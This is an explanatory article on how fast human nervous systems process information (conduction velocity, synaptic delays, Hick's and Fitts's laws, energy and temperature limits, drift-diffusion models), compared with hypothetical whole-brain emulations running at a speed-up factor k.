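# The Speed of Human Thought and the Speed of Minds Run as Software

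## What it means for a mind to be fast

The speed of thought is the pace at which a mind takes in information, makes decisions and acts on them. In humans that pace depends on nerve cells, whose signals take measurable time to travel and to pass from one cell to the next. A healthy adult needs about a fifth of a second to react to a sound or a light, and cannot cut that to a fiftieth by trying harder. A mind run as software would have no built-in pace, because a faster computer can run the same program and reach the same results sooner. A program that reproduced a human brain might therefore run slower than the original, at the same speed or much faster, but no such program exists. Physiologists have measured human speed since 1850, while claims about the speed of software minds rest on engineering estimates, philosophical arguments and tests of simulations that fall well short of a human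 mind.

### Four things called mental speed

Latency is the time from an input to the response it causes, such as the fraction of a second between a traffic light turning green and a driver's foot moving. Throughput is the amount of information processed per second, measured in bits, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. Long latency does not imply low throughput. A simultaneous interpreter talks a few seconds behind the speaker but translates as many sentences a minute as the speaker says. Estimates of throughput for human behaviour as a whole run as low as about 10 bits per second.

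A third sense concerns the rate of the underlying physical steps. In a brain, these are the electrical pulses of nerve cells and the chemical events between them, which take about a millisecond or longer. In a computer, they are the ticks of a processor, which come billions of times a second. A computer may need an enormous number of ticks to work out what a brain does in one millisecond, so the ratio of the two rates doesn't show that a computer thinks a million times faster. Calculating latency or throughput from the step rate also requires knowing how many steps a task takes and how many of them can happen at once.

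Felt duration is how long an experience seems to the person having it. An hour in a waiting room can seem long to one patient and short to another, even though the same amount of time passes for both and, as far as anyone can tell, their nerves work at the same speed. What determines felt duration is disputed, and a stopwatch can't settle the question the way it can settle how long a reaction took.

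### How a neuron signals

A neuron, or nerve cell, keeps a small voltage across its outer membrane. Signals from other cells push that voltage up or down. If it rises past a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charged atoms flow in, and the voltage jumps by about a tenth of a volt before falling back within a millisecond or so. This pulse, called a spike, travels along the axon, a thin fibre that may be shorter than a millimetre or as long as a leg. The spike sets off a fresh pulse in each stretch of membrane it reaches, so it arrives as strong as it started. Many axons are wrapped in myelin, a fatty insulation with regular gaps. In these axons the full pulse recurs only at the gaps, and the signal moves much faster. The speed at which a spike travels along the axon is its conduction velocity. At the far end, the axon meets the next cell at a synapse, usually a narrow gap. The spike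 releases a chemical that drifts across the gap and opens channels in the receiving cell, which shifts that cell's voltage. One spike is rarely enough to make the receiving cell fire, because the cell adds up the effects of many.

### Timing the nerve and the decision

In the 1840s most physiologists thought nerve signals travelled too fast to measure. Johannes Müller, the leading physiologist of the time, predicted that no one would ever have the means to measure their speed, as Donders recalled in *Die Schnelligkeit psychischer Processe* (1868, "The speed of mental processes"). According to Donders, others were given hope by the theory that conduction was a chemical and electrical process that renewed itself at every point of the nerve. If so, the signal might be fairly slow, and its speed could be measured even over a short nerve.

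Hermann von Helmholtz measured the speed of a nerve signal in 1850. He stimulated the nerve to a frog's muscle at one point close to the muscle and another further away, and timed the twitch from each. The trials differed only in how much nerve the signal had to cross, so the difference in time was how long it took to cross the extra length. The delays were between one and two thousandths of a second over nerves five or six centimetres long. Donders puts the speed at no more than 100 feet per second and notes that birds fly faster.

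Helmholtz could not expose the nerve in human subjects, so he gave them a faint electric shock on the skin and asked them to respond with the hand or the teeth as soon as they felt it, as Schmidgen describes in *Helmholtz's 'psychological' time experiments*. Mean reaction times ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 seconds. By comparing shocks to the big toe with shocks to the base of the spine, he calculated that the nerve signal travelled at about 62 metres per second.

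Donders pointed out that the calculation assumes the brain takes equally long to deal with a shock wherever it lands. He compared this to expecting a man who enters a room by one of two doors, on a different errand each time, to leave by a third after exactly the same interval. At Helmholtz's prompting, Nikolai Baxt later ran an experiment that did not involve the brain. He fixed a subject's arm in plaster, stimulated the nerve to the thumb muscles at the wrist and then above the elbow, and timed the twitches. This gave a speed of 33 metres per second, about half the earlier figure. In the summer of 1869, however, Helmholtz and Baxt kept getting values near 65, and by cooling limbs with ice they confirmed that temperature was affecting the result. At 33 metres per second a signal takes about 30 milliseconds to cover a metre, so most of an ordinary reaction time must come from something other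 than travel along the nerve.

Donders, professor of physiology at Utrecht, wanted to know how much of the remaining time was spent on thought. He listed twelve stages between stimulus and response, from the excitation of the sense organ to the muscle's first visible movement. Using the known conduction velocity, he estimated that perceiving and deciding together took at most a tenth of a second, but his data left open that they might have taken no time at all. So he adapted Helmholtz's subtraction method, adding a mental step instead of a length of nerve and measuring how much later the response came.

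Donders's best-known series used vowels. One person called out a vowel into a recording device and another repeated it as fast as possible, while a tuning fork traced a time scale. When Donders knew which vowel was coming, he answered in 201 milliseconds on average. When he had to repeat whichever of five vowels he heard, he took 284. In a third version, he might hear any of the vowels but had to answer only "i". He could hold his mouth ready for it, so he had to recognise the sound but not choose between replies. That took 237 milliseconds. Subtracting these averages gives 36 milliseconds for recognition and 47 for choosing the reply. Donders also did the subtraction on his fastest trials, which he thought the purest. He averaged the results from the two methods and got 39 milliseconds for recognition and 36 for the choice.

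Those figures are less reliable than their precision suggests. They come from one man on one evening. Many of Donders's other subjects blurted out an answer when they should have stayed silent, and he threw away any series in which this happened even once. Deciding whether to speak is also a kind of choice, so the third task may still involve choosing. The method also works only if an added step leaves the others unchanged, and later experiments showed that it often doesn't. Even in his own data, the time added by a choice depended on the task. Choosing between two vowels added 56 milliseconds, while choosing a hand according to the colour of a light added an average of 154 across five people. Donders attributed the difference to practice, since repeating a sound comes naturally and matching a hand to a colour is an arbitrary rule. Decisions therefore have no single duration. Researchers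 still use subtraction, though, and the Donders Institute's *Biography F.C. Donders* traces the logic of modern functional brain imaging back to it.

The same experiment shows why latency is a poor guide to throughput. If the five vowels were equally likely, each correct reply carried about 2.3 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 5). A reply took 0.284 seconds, so the rate during a reply was roughly 8 bits per second. But Donders ran one trial per turn of a hand-cranked cylinder, and a turn lasted about a second, so throughput over the whole session could not have been much above 2 bits per second.

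### What a brain emulation is

A brain emulation is a program that reproduces a brain's behaviour by computing the same internal dynamics at a chosen level of detail. Sandberg (2013), in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, describes the basic method as scanning the structure of a particular brain, building a software model from the scan, and running the model on suitable hardware, where it should behave essentially as the original did. The explainer *how to upload a mind in three not so easy steps* compares this to the programs that let a desktop computer play games written for a handheld console. The hardware is different, but the program carries out the same operations as the console, so the game plays as it would on the original.

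Researchers in the field distinguish emulation from simulation, which only has to match outputs. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) gives the example of a model built from someone's diary. It could write convincing new entries, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make something up. An emulation would retrieve the memory from the structures that stored it, or report that there was none. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) set a minimum standard in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, on the report's website: a model must cover nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate map of the synapses, represent the different types of cell, treat each neuron as at least a single point with its own activity, and run at the fine timescale of spikes. They say that work on the human brain has not gone beyond proof of concept. In May 2026,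 an article from the Allen Institute, a non-profit research organisation in Seattle, put human emulation a few decades away. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, a report in Oxford's research archive, says it may not be feasible even in theory.

### Faster, better, or more numerous

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways a mind could outdo a human one, of which speed is only one. An Effective Altruism Forum entry on *speed superintelligence* defines it as a system that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence gets its power from many minds working together, and a quality superintelligence from thinking better, whatever its speed.

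A faster mind reaches the same conclusions sooner, including the mistaken ones. Someone who could not find a proof in a lifetime of trying would still not find it if that lifetime were compressed into a month. Being faster is therefore different from being better, at least for any speed-up worth discussing. One objection is that a person with pencil, paper and unlimited patience can carry out the steps of any computer program. If a cleverer mind is itself a computation, an ordinary person could reproduce everything it produces, only far more slowly, and the difference in quality would really be one of speed. But that person would be following instructions without needing to understand any of the resulting ideas, and the work could take any number of lifetimes.

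A thousand people working for a day and one mind working a thousand times faster for a day both put in a thousand days of labour. If the job is to read a thousand unrelated files, they finish at the same time. But if each step depends on the result of the one before, as in a long derivation, the people spend most of their time waiting for each other, while the fast mind can keep working. The fast mind also remembers all thousand days itself, whereas the group has to share what it learns through reports and meetings. However, the fast mind's surroundings don't speed up with it. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide that summarises Bostrom's chapter, notes that the outside world would seem very slow to such a mind, and that being tiny or living in a virtual environment might partly make up for this.

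### Clock time, emulated time and k

Clock time is time as measured in the outside world. Emulated time is the amount of biological time that an emulation has computed. Many writers call it subjective time, but that name takes for granted that an emulation has experiences and that their felt length keeps step with the computation. The speed-up factor is the ratio between the two:

k = emulated time ÷ clock time

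At k = 1 the emulation runs at human speed. Engineers who simulate nervous systems more often quote the inverse, clock time divided by simulated time, which they call the real-time factor. A real-time factor below 1 means the simulation runs faster than the biological nervous system.

A simulation advances in time steps, which are short intervals of biological time, and at each step the computer updates the state of every modelled cell. The ratio k is the length of the time step divided by the time the computer takes to finish the update. If the time step is a tenth of a millisecond and the update also takes a tenth of a millisecond, k is 1. If the update takes a full millisecond, k is 0.1 and the emulation falls steadily behind the world. If it takes a ten-thousandth of a millisecond, k is 1,000.

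| Speed-up factor | Clock time | Emulated time |
|---|---|---|
| k = 5 | 1 hour | 5 hours |
| k = 1,000 | 1 day | 1,000 days, or about 2.7 years |
| k = 1,000,000 | about 32 seconds | 1 year |

These are consequences of a definition, not forecasts. Whether any machine could run a human brain at k = 5, or even at k = 1, is an engineering question that the table doesn't address.

The ratio k can also vary, since an operator could slow a program down, speed it up or stop it. Total emulated time is then the sum of the time emulated at each speed. An emulation that ran at k = 1,000 for one minute and was paused for the other fifty-nine would emulate 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours, in that hour. Its average k over the hour would be about 17, although it never ran at that speed.

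Three of the four senses of mental speed can be calculated directly from k. At k = 1,000, an emulation with a human reaction time of 200 milliseconds would respond after 0.2 milliseconds of clock time, ignoring input and output delays. Its throughput per clock second would be a thousand times the human figure, if information reached it fast enough, and its modelled neurons would fire a thousand times as often. Measured in emulated time, all three would match the human figures, so the reaction would still take 200 milliseconds. Felt duration, the fourth sense, cannot be calculated this way. The formula gives 2.7 years of computed brain activity for a day of clock time at k = 1,000, but it cannot be used to determine whether anyone would experience that activity as 2.7 years.

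## Why nerve cells cannot simply run faster

A living brain can't switch to faster hardware, as an emulation could. Delays in light-sensitive cells, nerve fibres, synapses, membranes and muscles together set its pace. Each delay has its own cause, so a change that shortens one may not shorten the others, and sometimes it lengthens them.

### From eye to finger

Suppose someone presses a button as soon as a lamp lights, and takes 200 milliseconds to do it. Rounded textbook values divide the time roughly like this:

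| Stage | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| The retina turns light into spikes | 35 ms |
| The spikes travel to the visual cortex | 15 ms |
| The brain processes them and issues a command | 100 ms |
| The command travels from the motor cortex to the hand | 20 ms |
| The muscle builds up enough force to move the button | 30 ms |

Transduction, the conversion of light into an electrical signal, is slow because it is chemical. A pigment molecule absorbs light and changes shape, which sets off a chain of enzyme reactions that closes channels in the cell's membrane. The chain amplifies the signal enough for a single photon to have a measurable effect, but it takes tens of milliseconds. In the inner ear, sound bends tiny hairs on the cells and pulls their channels open directly, without a chain of chemical reactions. This is the main reason people react to a click some 30 or 40 milliseconds sooner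 than to a flash.

Conduction takes little time outside the brain, where the fibres are thick. *Cortical dynamics in hand/forelimb S1 and M1 evoked by brief photostimulation*, a study of mice, cites about 20 milliseconds for a signal from the human hand to reach the cortex. Over roughly a metre, that is about 50 metres per second, which falls between the two speeds that Helmholtz and Baxt repeatedly measured in the arm. Signals move far more slowly inside the cortex. In the mice, the signal travelled from paw to sensory cortex at an effective 3 metres per second, then spread to the motor cortex at 0.14 metres per second, which took another 10 milliseconds. Both speeds include synaptic delays.

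At each synapse, the chemical transmitter takes only about a microsecond to cross the gap. Most of the delay comes before that, while the arriving spike opens calcium channels and the calcium makes small packets of transmitter fuse with the membrane. At fast synapses in a warm mammalian brain, the total delay is under a millisecond. *Timing of neurotransmission at fast synapses in the mammalian brain* (Sabatini and Regehr, 1996) notes that this delay limits how quickly neurons can communicate. But a signal that crosses ten synapses in a row loses only a few milliseconds to these delays.

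The receiving cell usually adds more. Its membrane stores charge and also leaks it, so its voltage lags behind the current that the synapses feed in. The lag has a time constant, τ, which is the time the voltage needs to cover about 63 per cent of the way to its final value:

τ = membrane resistance × membrane capacitance

A square centimetre of membrane has a capacitance of about one microfarad and, in a typical cortical cell at rest, a resistance of 10,000 to 20,000 ohms. The product of the two is the membrane's time constant, 10 to 20 milliseconds. Constant input makes cells in a working brain leakier and therefore quicker, and a strong volley of input can push a cell past its threshold in a fraction of the time constant. Even so, a step from one cortical area to the next takes something like 10 milliseconds, including conduction, synaptic transmission and the membrane's response. Only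 about ten such steps in a row can therefore fit into the 100 milliseconds in the middle of the table, which is also the most that Donders allowed for perceiving and deciding.

No change to the brain would shorten the last stage, which takes place in the muscle. A spike in the motor nerve releases calcium inside the muscle fibres, protein filaments begin to slide past each other, and the slack in the tendon must be taken up before the finger moves.

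### Thicker fibres

A thick fibre conducts faster than a thin one because the current inside it meets less resistance and reaches further ahead. In an unmyelinated axon of diameter d, the resistance of the interior is proportional to 1/d², and the resistance of the surrounding membrane is proportional to 1/d. The distance a voltage spreads before it fades is proportional to the square root of membrane resistance divided by interior resistance, so it grows with the square root of d. The time each patch of membrane needs to respond doesn't depend on d, so velocity also grows with the square root of d. In myelinated fibres, the gaps in the insulation are spaced roughly in proportion to d, and the signal takes about the same time to travel from one gap to the next, so velocity grows roughly in proportion to d.

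For a given length, a fibre's volume grows with the square of its diameter. To double the velocity, a myelinated fibre must be twice as thick, which takes 4 times the volume, while an unmyelinated fibre must be 4 times as thick, which takes 16 times the volume. The axon that triggers a squid's escape jet is unmyelinated. It can be half a millimetre wide or more and carries spikes at about 20 metres per second. A mammal gets the same speed from a myelinated fibre a few thousandths of a millimetre across.

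A skull has no room for many thick fibres, and making room would undo much of the gain. Laughlin and Sejnowski (2003), in *Communication in Neuronal Networks*, put the white matter, which consists of long-range fibres, at 44 per cent of the volume of the human cortex. Suppose every one of these fibres doubled its velocity. At their old lengths they would fill 4 times the space, and the cortex would swell to 2.3 times its volume. But a wider brain has longer fibres, which need still more space. If s is the factor by which distances grow, the brain stops swelling when

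s³ = 0.56 + (0.44 × 4 × s)

which gives an s of about 1.46. The cortex now has three times its old volume. Signals travel twice as fast over paths that are 46 per cent longer, so the delay falls by 27 per cent instead of by half.

Thickening the fibres further barely helps. If velocity rises tenfold, the 4 in the equation becomes 100, but the delay still falls by only about a third. It can never fall by more than that, because distances eventually grow almost as fast as velocity. The calculation assumes that white matter consists entirely of myelinated fibre and that the volume of the grey matter stays the same, so the exact percentages mean little, but the limit comes from the geometry and more accurate figures would not remove it.

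The same trade-off applies on a smaller scale in grey matter, the layer that holds the cell bodies and synapses. Axons and dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its input, make up about 60 per cent of it. Laughlin and Sejnowski report an analysis in which this fraction minimises local delays. Thinner fibres would conduct more slowly, and thicker ones would push the cells further apart, so if the analysis is right, neither change would make local signalling faster.

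Bigger brains need disproportionately more wiring, even when their fibres stay the same thickness. Across 59 species of mammal, white matter volume grows as roughly the 1.23 power of grey matter volume, so ten times the grey matter comes with about 17 times the white. Brains limit this wiring by keeping most connections short. Two neurons in the same cortical column, a millimetre across, have about a one in a hundred chance of being directly connected, compared with about one in a million for distant neurons.

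### The speed-up that comes with growing up

Long-range signals in the human brain do get faster with age, over about three decades. *Developmental trajectory of transmission speed in the human brain* (van Blooijs, van den Boom and colleagues, 2023) measured this in 74 people aged 4 to 51 who had electrodes on the surface of the brain in preparation for epilepsy surgery. The team sent a one-millisecond pulse through one pair of electrodes and timed the first response at other electrodes connected by known bundles of fibres. Between the parietal and frontal lobes, the response peaked at around 45 milliseconds in three young children and at 25 to 30 milliseconds in three adults.

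Dividing the length of each bundle by the delay gave speeds of roughly 1.5 to 3 metres per second in children aged 6 to 13 and 3 to 6 in adults. The delay shrank by about 0.73 milliseconds a year before the age of ten and about 0.43 milliseconds a year between twenty and thirty, then levelled off near 25 milliseconds some time after thirty. Short fibres that link neighbouring folds of the cortex also became faster with age, but reached only 2 or 3 metres per second, possibly because they are thinner.

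These speeds are low partly because the team calculated them from the delay to the peak of the response, which includes the time taken by the synapse and the receiving cells as well as travel along the fibre. True conduction velocity must be somewhat higher. The children and adults were different people, and all of them had epilepsy, although van Blooijs and colleagues found no consistent difference between delays inside and outside the regions where seizures began. The twofold gain appeared in both long and short connections, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one pathway.

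A child's brain is close to its adult size by the age of six or so, so most of this gain didn't have to make up for longer paths. It depends on the growth of myelin, which continues into late adolescence, and perhaps on thicker axons. An adult can't get another doubling the same way, because the brain has already made these changes and lacks the space to thicken the fibres that remain thin. Human axons range from 0.16 to 9 thousandths of a millimetre in diameter, and there is room for only a small number near the top of that range.

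### More spikes

Neurons could also fire more often. This would bring a receiving cell to its threshold sooner, though each spike would take just as long to arrive. A brain that did everything in half the time would have to fire its neurons at twice the rate.

The refractory period limits how often a nerve cell can fire. After a spike, the sodium channels that produced it can't reopen for about a millisecond, and until they recover, no input can make the cell fire again. For a few milliseconds after that, firing takes a stronger input than usual. A cell therefore can't fire much more than 1,000 times a second. Some cells in the auditory brainstem can follow inputs at more than 600 a second, but rates that high are unknown in the cortex in ordinary use. *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) cites recordings from monkeys working on a task, in which neurons reached up to 100 spikes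 a second for short periods.

Average rates are far lower, and the reason seems to be limited energy. A spike lets sodium into the cell and potassium out, and the synapses it activates do the same in the cells they contact. Pumps in the membrane then move the ions back, using ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. From measurements of glucose use, Lennie calculated that the human cortex makes about 3.4 × 10²¹ molecules of ATP a minute. The pumps get half of that and use most of it to keep cells at their resting voltage, which leaves about 3.9 × 10²⁰ molecules a minute for spikes. Restoring the ions after one spike uses 2.2 × 10⁹ molecules, and the cortex has 1.9 × 10¹⁰ neurons. The supply is therefore enough for an average of 0.16 spikes per second in each neuron, or about one every six seconds.

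If a strong signal means ten spikes in a fifth of a second, the cortex has enough energy for only one neuron in 312 to send one at any moment. If its neurons averaged 1.8 spikes per second, the cortex would need more energy than the whole brain now uses, and at an average of 13 it would need more than the whole body uses.

The figure of 0.16 spikes per second is an estimate based on other estimates. When Lennie set every doubtful quantity to a value that lowered the energy needed per spike, he got 0.94. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) cites his paper for an average of "a few spikes per second" in mammalian cortex, which is well above what he calculated for humans and closer to values for rodents. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* gives averages of 1.5 to 4 per second from recordings in rodents. Human neurons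 plausibly fire less often than rodent neurons, since Lennie estimates that each spike uses 3.3 times as much energy as in a rat, while a gram of human cortex uses only a third as much glucose.

Lennie took his method from an earlier energy budget for the rodent brain. In *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (2001), Attwell and Laughlin attributed 47 per cent of the energy to spikes, 34 per cent to their effects on receiving cells and 13 per cent to maintaining resting voltages. They calculated that one extra spike per neuron per second would raise oxygen use by 145 millilitres an hour for every 100 grams of grey matter. Later work lowered the estimate of the energy each spike uses. *Synapses*, a review of the brain's energy use, explains that the 2001 budget extrapolated from the squid's giant axon, where the sodium and potassium channels are open together for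 longer, which wastes more ions. Revised figures for rodents attribute about 20 per cent of the energy to spikes and 50 per cent to their effects on receiving cells.

The correction matters less for the human estimate than it might seem, because by Lennie's estimate, sending a spike along the axon and through the cell accounts for only about 39 per cent of the energy the spike uses. Most of the rest is used at the synapses. Even if sending the spike took no energy, the average firing rate that the energy supply could sustain would still be below 0.3 spikes per second.

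Energy is nevertheless a weaker barrier to a small speed-up than these numbers make it seem. Spikes take only 13 per cent of the cortex's energy in Lennie's budget, so doubling their number would raise its energy use by only 13 per cent. A cortex at double speed would also need membranes that respond in half the time, which means halving their resistance. That would double the leak and add up to another 28 per cent, the share that neurons now use to maintain their resting voltages. The total increase, around 40 per cent, is large, but a person could probably supply it by eating more. At ten times the speed, the same arithmetic gives nearly five times the cortex's present energy use, or about twice what the whole brain uses today. Blood would have to deliver the extra fuel and carry away the heat.

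Noise also raises the energy a neuron needs to send information faster. A single neuron could pass on more information per second if its signal stood out more clearly from the random opening and closing of its channels. But Laughlin and Sejnowski point out that clarity grows only with the square root of the number of channels, so a signal twice as clear needs four times the channels and four times the energy. Splitting the information among many noisy neurons takes less energy, and brains appear to do this.

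### A warmer brain

Warmth speeds up nearly every step at once, from the enzymes in the retina to the sliding filaments in the muscle. Baxt and Helmholtz ran into the effect when they put ice on their subjects' arms. Biologists express it with a coefficient called Q10, the factor by which a process speeds up when the temperature rises by 10 °C. For any other rise, from T₁ to T₂,

new rate ÷ old rate = Q10^((T₂ − T₁)/10)

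*Thermosensory Roles of G Protein‐Coupled Receptors and Other Cellular Factors in Animals* gives Q10 values of 1 to 3 for typical processes in cells and 2.4 to 4 for the opening and closing of ion channels. The most current that an open channel can carry rises much less, with a Q10 of 1.2 to 1.5. The formula turns these values into modest gains at temperatures a person could tolerate:

| Q10 | Gain from 1 °C | Gain from 2 °C |
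|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4% | 8% |
| 2 | 7% | 15% |
| 3 | 12% | 25% |
| 4 | 15% | 32% |

Doubling the rate of a process with a Q10 of 3 would take 6.3 °C of warming, which would bring a human brain to about 43 °C.

Body temperature varies by up to a degree or so over the day, and people tend to perform better when it is high. The daily clock might cause both. *Relationship between alertness, performance, and body temperature in humans* (2002) describes an experiment that separated temperature from the clock. Fourteen people lived on a schedule their internal clocks couldn't follow, so they took tests at every combination of clock phase and hours awake. At the same clock phase, they still had better working memory and attention when their bodies were warmer, and the slowest tenth of their reactions were faster. This is a correlation, so something else that varies with temperature, such as arousal,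 could be responsible.

Schultz Martins, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *The Clamping of End-Tidal Carbon Dioxide Does Not Influence Cognitive Function Performance*, raised the core body temperature of eleven men by 1.5 °C by pumping hot water through suits they wore. The men's average time to press a key when a card turned over fell by about 9 per cent in one session and 11 per cent in the other, with no significant increase in errors. Heating the skin alone made no significant difference, and the men stayed fast when cold water cooled the skin but not the core. The speed-up from warming the core corresponds to a Q10 of about 2, which is within the usual range for biological processes. However, the men always did the hot tests after the cool ones, so practice may account for part of the gain, even though they had done the tests three times on an earlier day.

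Other experiments had different results. In *Passive Heat Exposure Alters Perception and Executive Function*, Malcolm, Cooper and colleagues (2018) tested 41 men before and after an hour's rest in a room at nearly 40 °C and found slower responses than after an hour at 21 °C. *Alterations in cognitive performance during passive hyperthermia are task dependent* cites a study in which heat made reactions faster but less accurate. This may just be the speed-accuracy trade-off, in which faster answers contain more errors, all else equal. Discomfort and distraction probably cancel the gain in speed from heat in some experiments but not in others.

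According to *Shifting focus*, a review of how people adapt to heat, performance improves until core temperature reaches about 38.5 °C, levels off, and declines above about 39 °C, starting with complex tasks. So the useful range ends about 1.5 degrees above normal, where the gain is about 10 per cent. Doctors usually define heat stroke, which can be fatal, as a core temperature above 40 °C together with confusion or other signs that the brain is failing.

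Heat disrupts nerve cells partly because it speeds up their processes unevenly. A spike depends on sodium rushing in before potassium rushes out. *Thermal block of action potentials is primarily due to voltage-dependent potassium currents*, a modelling study, traces the failure of spikes in overheated axons mainly to the potassium current. If this outward current builds up too soon, it cancels the inward sodium current before the spike can spread.

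### Parts that have to keep time with each other

Speeding up only one part of the brain can do harm even if it produces no extra heat, because many circuits depend on signals arriving together or in a particular order. The brain locates some sounds by comparing, to within microseconds, when spikes from the two ears arrive. The largest difference a human head produces is about 0.65 milliseconds. If spikes took 3 milliseconds to reach the point of comparison and a change cut that time by a tenth for one ear, the error would be 0.3 milliseconds, and a voice straight ahead would seem to come from well off to one side.

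Learning depends on timing too. Laughlin and Sejnowski describe how a synapse can grow stronger or weaker depending on which of the two neurons it connects fires first. Shortening one path by a few milliseconds could reverse the order and weaken a connection that experience used to strengthen. A brain could perhaps relearn its timing, as children's brains presumably do while their fibres mature over many years.

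Evolution seems to have kept the timing of brain activity stable even as brain size changed greatly. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) summarises work by the neuroscientist György Buzsáki and his colleagues on brain rhythms, the regular waves of electrical activity that large groups of neurons produce. Mammalian brains differ in volume by a factor of several thousand, but their main rhythms have similar frequencies and shapes. Signals have much farther to travel in a large brain, so they ought to arrive later. Buzsáki, Nikos Logothetis and Wolf Singer suggest that a small number of very thick, fast axons compensate for the extra distance.

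The reason the rhythms stay the same is less clear. Buzsáki has proposed that muscles set the pace. Actin and myosin, the proteins that make muscle contract, have much the same basic properties in all mammals, so commands from the brain have to arrive within similar windows of time whatever the size of the animal. Jiang concludes that a stream of intentions running orders of magnitude faster than the body would need a kind of temporal organisation that brains never evolved. Buzsáki's proposal explains why a faster motor system would be of little use to an animal with ordinary muscles. It explains less about activity that never leads to movement, such as silent arithmetic. The rhythms could also be similar across species because the membranes and synapses of mammalian neurons have much the same time constants in a mouse as in a whale.

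*Temperature-robust activity patterns arise from coordinated axonal Sodium channel properties* examines axons in the circuit that drives the stomach of crustaceans, cold-blooded animals whose bodies warm and cool with the sea. Conduction velocity in these axons changes only modestly with temperature, although the ion channels in axons can respond far more strongly. Stable timing apparently benefited these animals more than extra speed on warm days would have.

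All these objections concern changes that shorten some delays in the brain more than others. If every delay shrank by the same factor, spikes would still arrive in the same order, with the intervals between them in the same proportions, and only their timing relative to the body and the outside world would be wrong. No drug, mutation or heater can shrink every delay equally, but an emulation running at k = 2 would do so by definition.

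### Which limits are physical

Some of the limits come from the materials. A cell membrane is two molecules thick, which fixes its capacitance, so it can respond faster only by leaking more. Axons conduct signals by moving ions through salt water inside a leaky tube, which is why their speed depends on their thickness. Noise from single ion channels sets a minimum axon diameter of about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre, which limits how tightly a brain can pack its wiring. Evolution has also left little room to make the spike more efficient. According to the review *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, a spike lets in only about 25 per cent more sodium than the theoretical minimum.

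Other limits reflect what evolution happened to select. *Temperature manipulation of neuronal dynamics in a forebrain motor control nucleus* gives the normal temperature of a bird's brain as 40 °C, which would endanger a person. Neurons can therefore work at that temperature if the rest of the animal suits it, and with Q10 values of 2 to 3, the three extra degrees would make most processes 23 to 39 per cent faster. The brain's fuel supply and the size of the skull suited animals that had to find food and give birth. Some neurons connect without chemical synapses, through pores that pass current directly and with almost no delay, but these junctions can't amplify a signal as a chemical synapse can.

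A redesigned brain of living cells might combine a higher temperature, a richer blood supply and more direct junctions. No one has built one, but the factors above suggest it would run tens of per cent faster, or perhaps twice as fast. A thousandfold gain would require spikes that last a microsecond and long-range signals that travel at several kilometres per second, and nothing that works by moving ions across a membrane comes near either. Metal wires would remove the limit on conduction, but the result would no longer be a brain of nerve cells. It would still face some constraints because, as Laughlin and Sejnowski observe, computer chips also give off more heat as they run faster and suffer more from noise as their parts shrink.

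## How fast people can decide, read and speak

When a response is difficult, people spend most of their response time deciding. In a 200-millisecond button press, turning light into nerve impulses, carrying the signals and moving the finger take about 100 milliseconds in total. These stages take no longer when the question is harder. If someone needs a second to pick the right button out of several, they spend about 900 milliseconds recognising the signal and choosing an answer, so halving all the other delays would shorten the response by only 50 milliseconds.

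### More options, longer decisions

In 1952 the psychologist William Edmund Hick measured how reaction time grows with the number of options. Zheng and Meister describe the experiment: between two and ten lamps flashed in random order, and the subject made the movement that matched each lamp. Reaction time rose with the logarithm of the number of lamps, a result now known as Hick's law:

reaction time = a + b × log₂(n)

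Here n is the number of equally likely options, a is the time for everything that doesn't depend on the choice, and b is the extra time for each bit. (Hick used n + 1 instead of n, to count "no lamp yet" as another possibility.) If a is 200 milliseconds and b is 150, choosing between two options takes 350 milliseconds, four options take 500 and eight take 650, so each doubling adds 150. A brain that repeatedly ruled out half the remaining options would produce this pattern, but so would other processes.

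Ray Hyman repeated the experiment in 1953 and measured the choices in bits, which extended the law to options that are not equally likely. If one lamp lights on 90 per cent of trials and another on 10 per cent, each flash carries an average of 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit when both are equally likely, and people react faster on average. Zheng and Meister estimate the information rate in such experiments at about 5 bits per second.

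The value of b depends heavily on how naturally the response follows from the signal. In *Human information processing in complex networks* (2019), people pressed whichever keys a display indicated, and each additional bit added only 32 milliseconds. Donders's vowel experiment gives 36 milliseconds per bit, compared with 154 for choosing a hand by the colour of a light. Every response also takes the fixed time a, so throughput is lower than the 31 bits per second that 32 milliseconds per bit would suggest.

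Paul Fitts found a similar rule for movement in 1954. The difficulty of hitting a target, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of twice its distance divided by its width. A target 2 centimetres wide and 16 centimetres away has a difficulty of 4 bits, and halving its width adds one more. Fitts divided this difficulty by the movement time and got a fairly constant rate across conditions, according to *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*. His practised subjects managed 10 to 12 bits per second. People pointing with a computer mouse in *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* averaged about 5 to 6.

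### Gathering evidence until there is enough

Hick's law predicts only average times. The drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, also explains why the same person takes 400 milliseconds on one trial and 700 on the next, and why some answers are wrong.

A person watches a cloud of jittering dots and judges whether it is moving left or right. Each glimpse slightly favours one answer, sometimes the wrong one. In the model, the brain keeps a running total of this evidence. The total wanders because the evidence is noisy, but on average it drifts towards the correct answer. When it reaches one of two thresholds, the person responds.

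The average speed of the drift is the drift rate, v, which *Disentangling the Effects of Processing Speed* treats as a measure of how fast a person takes in information. The distance between the thresholds, B, reflects caution. Non-decision time covers everything else, including sensing the dots and moving the finger. If the total starts halfway between the thresholds and the noise is set to a standard size of 1, then

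error rate = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(vB))

mean decision time = (B ÷ 2v) × (e^(vB) − 1) ÷ (e^(vB) + 1)

With a drift rate of 2 per second and a non-decision time of 300 milliseconds, these formulas give:

| Distance between thresholds | Mean response time | Errors | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,046 ms | 0.2% | 0.93 bits/s |
| 2 | 782 ms | 1.8% | 1.11 bits/s |
| 1 | 490 ms | 12% | 0.96 bits/s |
| 0.5 | 358 ms | 27% | 0.45 bits/s |

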